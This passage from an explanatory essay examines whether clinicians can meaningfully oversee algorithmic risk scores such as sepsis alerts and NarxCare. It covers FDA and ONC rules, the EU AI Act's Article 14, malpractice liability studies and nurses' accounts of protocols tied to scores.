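3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

A developer whose software meets all four conditions doesn't need FDA clearance, so the clinician's review in effect replaces the regulator's. But the fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to do, and Congress did not require developers to show that clinicians who review the basis of a score can tell when it is wrong.

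The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The guidance, which isn't binding, recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and showing clinicians relevant unknowns such as missing or corrupted data. A nurse could learn from such a display that a score leaves out her patient's confusion, but not how much of the confusion's effect the other inputs had already captured.

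The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its basis. Its examples show how the same kind of score can fall on either side of the line:

| Score | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
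| The same risk within the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, from clinical characteristics | Doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulates it as a device |

By this reasoning, a sepsis alert that calls for treatment within hours is a device even if it lists all its inputs. Whether slower warnings are devices is less clear because the FDA did not define "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

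In other respects, the FDA has relaxed its position. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 2022 guidance required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation, whereas the agency now accepts a single one in some cases and no longer treats risk scoring as a bar to exemption. The law firm also criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The agency could have cited stronger evidence, such as the finding that radiologists followed wrong suggestions on mammograms. That finding supports the FDA's concern but casts doubt on the remedy, because the radiologists could review the images for themselves.

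### Disclosure and discrimination

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "source attributes" included who had built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to show them these attributes.

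ONC has since repealed the requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools (The Legal 500, *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*). The American Hospital Association had asked the agency in a letter to keep the requirement (summarised in TechTarget, *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*). Hospitals and clinicians also objected that the repeal would leave them to vet AI themselves, and ONC may return to the subject in a later rule (The Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification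 Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026).

Low use by clinicians is a poor measure of the disclosures' value. A nurse answering an alert at 2 a.m. won't read 31 facts about the model, but a hospital committee needs to read them only once to learn, for example, that the developers tested the model on very few transplant patients, and then warn everyone who uses the score. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to get it. Developers who want to stay outside the FDA's device rules also have a reason to keep describing their models' inputs and tests.

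The repeal leaves another duty in place. Under regulations that implement Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, health providers that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their "patient care decision support tools" use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The duty covers paper scores as well as software. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, for example, gives men and women different points for the same haemoglobin. A hospital that uses the score must consider whether this difference disadvantages either group, though the difference isn't unlawful in itself.

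ONC had presented its disclosure rules as a way to help hospitals meet this duty. Hospitals will now have the same duty but no standard way to get the information. They can hardly rely on individual clinicians to override the scores, since explanations did little to help clinicians reject the biased X-ray models.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the power to override into law. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

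- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that assigns a nurse to check sepsis scores but makes her get permission before dismissing one would struggle to show that she has the necessary authority.

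Article 14 adds requirements for developers, while the American exemption removes them. Both have the same weakness, though, because clinicians who are aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it. Even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI did worse when given flawed advice.

The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date is for uses the Act lists, including emergency patient triage. The second is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, so it matters more for most hospital risk scores. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would no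 longer apply to them directly.

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered what "solely" means in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The bank made the final decision on each loan, but the court held that producing the score could itself count as an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. It is unclear how courts would apply this to a sepsis score, but the judgment suggests that a formal power to disagree may not be enough to avoid the restriction if people rarely use it.

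### The liability bind

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this caused the harm. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through what this means for a doctor who receives a recommendation from an AI system. Patients come to harm in four of their scenarios:

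| The system recommends | The recommendation is | The doctor | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Yes |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows it | Yes |

In every row, only the doctor who gives standard care is safe from liability, whether or not the system was right. Price and his colleagues concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which loses much of AI's potential value. They also expected the standard of care to change as doctors came to accept such systems.

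A doctor using a risk score may not know whether a court would regard following it or overriding it as standard care. Suppose a hospital's protocol requires the full sepsis bundle after every alert. If a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient dies of sepsis, the family's lawyer can present the protocol as evidence of what a competent doctor would have done. If the doctor follows a false alert and gives two litres of fluid to a patient with heart failure, the lawyer can ask why the doctor ignored the diagnosis in the chart.

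Experiments with members of the public suggest how jurors might react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. They were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected a recommendation of unusual care. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of doctors who follow unusual advice than Price and his colleagues' analysis implies.

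Overriding a correct warning looks riskier. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 56% if the radiologist had not used AI and 50% if the AI had missed it too. When participants also learned that half of the system's positive findings were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49%. Most sepsis alerts are false, so a hospital that measures its alert's positive predictive value may give its staff a useful defence.

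In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's group, participants were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than one who had read it only once, with the result already available. Recording their own judgement first could therefore protect clinicians legally, though it did not clearly help the veterinary radiologists tell good advice from bad.

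These participants read short scenarios online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Most claims never reach a jury. The scenarios were about treatments and scans, so they don't show how jurors would respond to a doctor who had dismissed a 12% risk.

Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of how well clinicians override scores. The nurse who dismissed 60 sepsis alerts was wrong about three of them. A court might hear about one of the three, but nobody sues over the 57 patients she correctly left alone. Because only wrong dismissals carry this risk, a clinician who fears a lawsuit needs to be surer before dismissing an alert. If *L* is again the relative harm of a missed case, the benefit of dismissing alerts equals the harm when *L*/(1 + *L*) of the dismissals are right. If the clinician also expects a personal harm of *K* from each wrong dismissal,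 measured in the same units, this threshold becomes (*L* + *K*)/(1 + *L* + *K*). With *L* at 4, a *K* of 15 for the risk of a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing raises the threshold from 80% to 95%. If a patient's alert has an 88% chance of being false, withholding treatment would be reasonable at the 80% threshold but not at 95%.

Patients in the European Union may find it easier to sue the developer instead of the clinician under a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Developers who share liability for wrong scores would have more reason to prevent them. But a developer could still argue that the clinician should have caught the error, particularly if the instructions told clinicians to use their own judgement.

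### When an optional score is hard to refuse

Opioid prescribing shows how an optional score can become almost compulsory when doctors face personal consequences. US states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, and many require doctors to check them before prescribing an opioid. NarxCare, software used in many of these databases, turns a patient's record into scores from 000 to 999, including one for overdose risk. Its maker says doctors should not base a decision on the score alone.

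In *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (WIRED, 2021), Maia Szalavitz describes a woman with severe pain from endometriosis who was refused opioids in hospital. Her gynaecologist then ended her care, citing her NarxCare score. She later found that the score was probably high because her record included drugs that vets had prescribed for her dogs. A doctor could have discovered this faulty input by asking her about the prescriptions.

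Doctors have little incentive to question a high opioid risk score. In *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argues that fear of investigation pushes prescribers to defer to these scores, because law enforcement agencies use the same databases to look for suspicious prescribing. A doctor who prescribes despite a high score may have to defend the decision if the patient overdoses. If the doctor refuses, the patient is left in pain and may also struggle to get treatment elsewhere. These incentives are the same for every patient with a high score, but they don't show how often doctors defer to it.

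Nurses face a similar problem when a hospital ties a protocol to a score. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes Melissa Beebe, an experienced cancer nurse in California who received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure it was wrong, because leukaemia can raise the white blood cell count without infection. The hospital's rules let her override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she could face discipline if she was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood, although she believed this was unnecessary.

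An unneeded blood test does limited harm, but the next step in a protocol can be dangerous. In 2025 the Associated Press reported on Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada whose patient triggered a sepsis alert. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis and might not be able to clear so much fluid, but a supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slower infusion only because a doctor stepped in.

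National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 nurses in 2023. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Only 17% of this group said they could override it on their own authority. The union campaigns against such systems, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. It also doesn't show that nurses are usually right when they object. A hospital has a legitimate reason to require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a sepsis alert. The problem in Hart's case was that the first person he asked repeated the protocol instead of looking at the patient.

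### Do oversight rules ask for the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He objects that people have not shown they can provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on the person who was supposed to catch the error instead of on those who built or bought the system.

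Green wrote about government, but much of the medical evidence also fits his first objection. Clinicians seldom noticed the bias in the X-ray models, and in Pennsylvania their adjustments made risk scores less accurate. His second objection closely fits the American exemption. A developer can avoid FDA review because a clinician can check the software's advice, and the clinician may then be liable for failing to check it.

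Hospitals shouldn't take away the power to override just because clinicians sometimes use it badly. Hart's patient would have been in more danger if nobody had been able to change the treatment, and a doctor must be able to depart from a protocol when a patient refuses it. The evidence of failure is also mixed. Physicians in the intensive-care simulation stopped most of the dangerous doses, and call screeners in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. Making scores binding would prevent these corrections along with the bad overrides, even where nobody had tested the score on local patients.

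Green doesn't propose making scores binding either. He would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify its use and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works before the public or its representatives approve the plan. For a hospital score, that could mean a trial in which ordinary staff, with their usual workload, see both sound and faulty scores. If they rejected faulty scores no more often than sound ones, the regulator could not count their review as a safeguard, and the developer would have to show that the score was safe without it. Neither the fourth condition of the American exemption nor Article 14 expressly requires such a trial.
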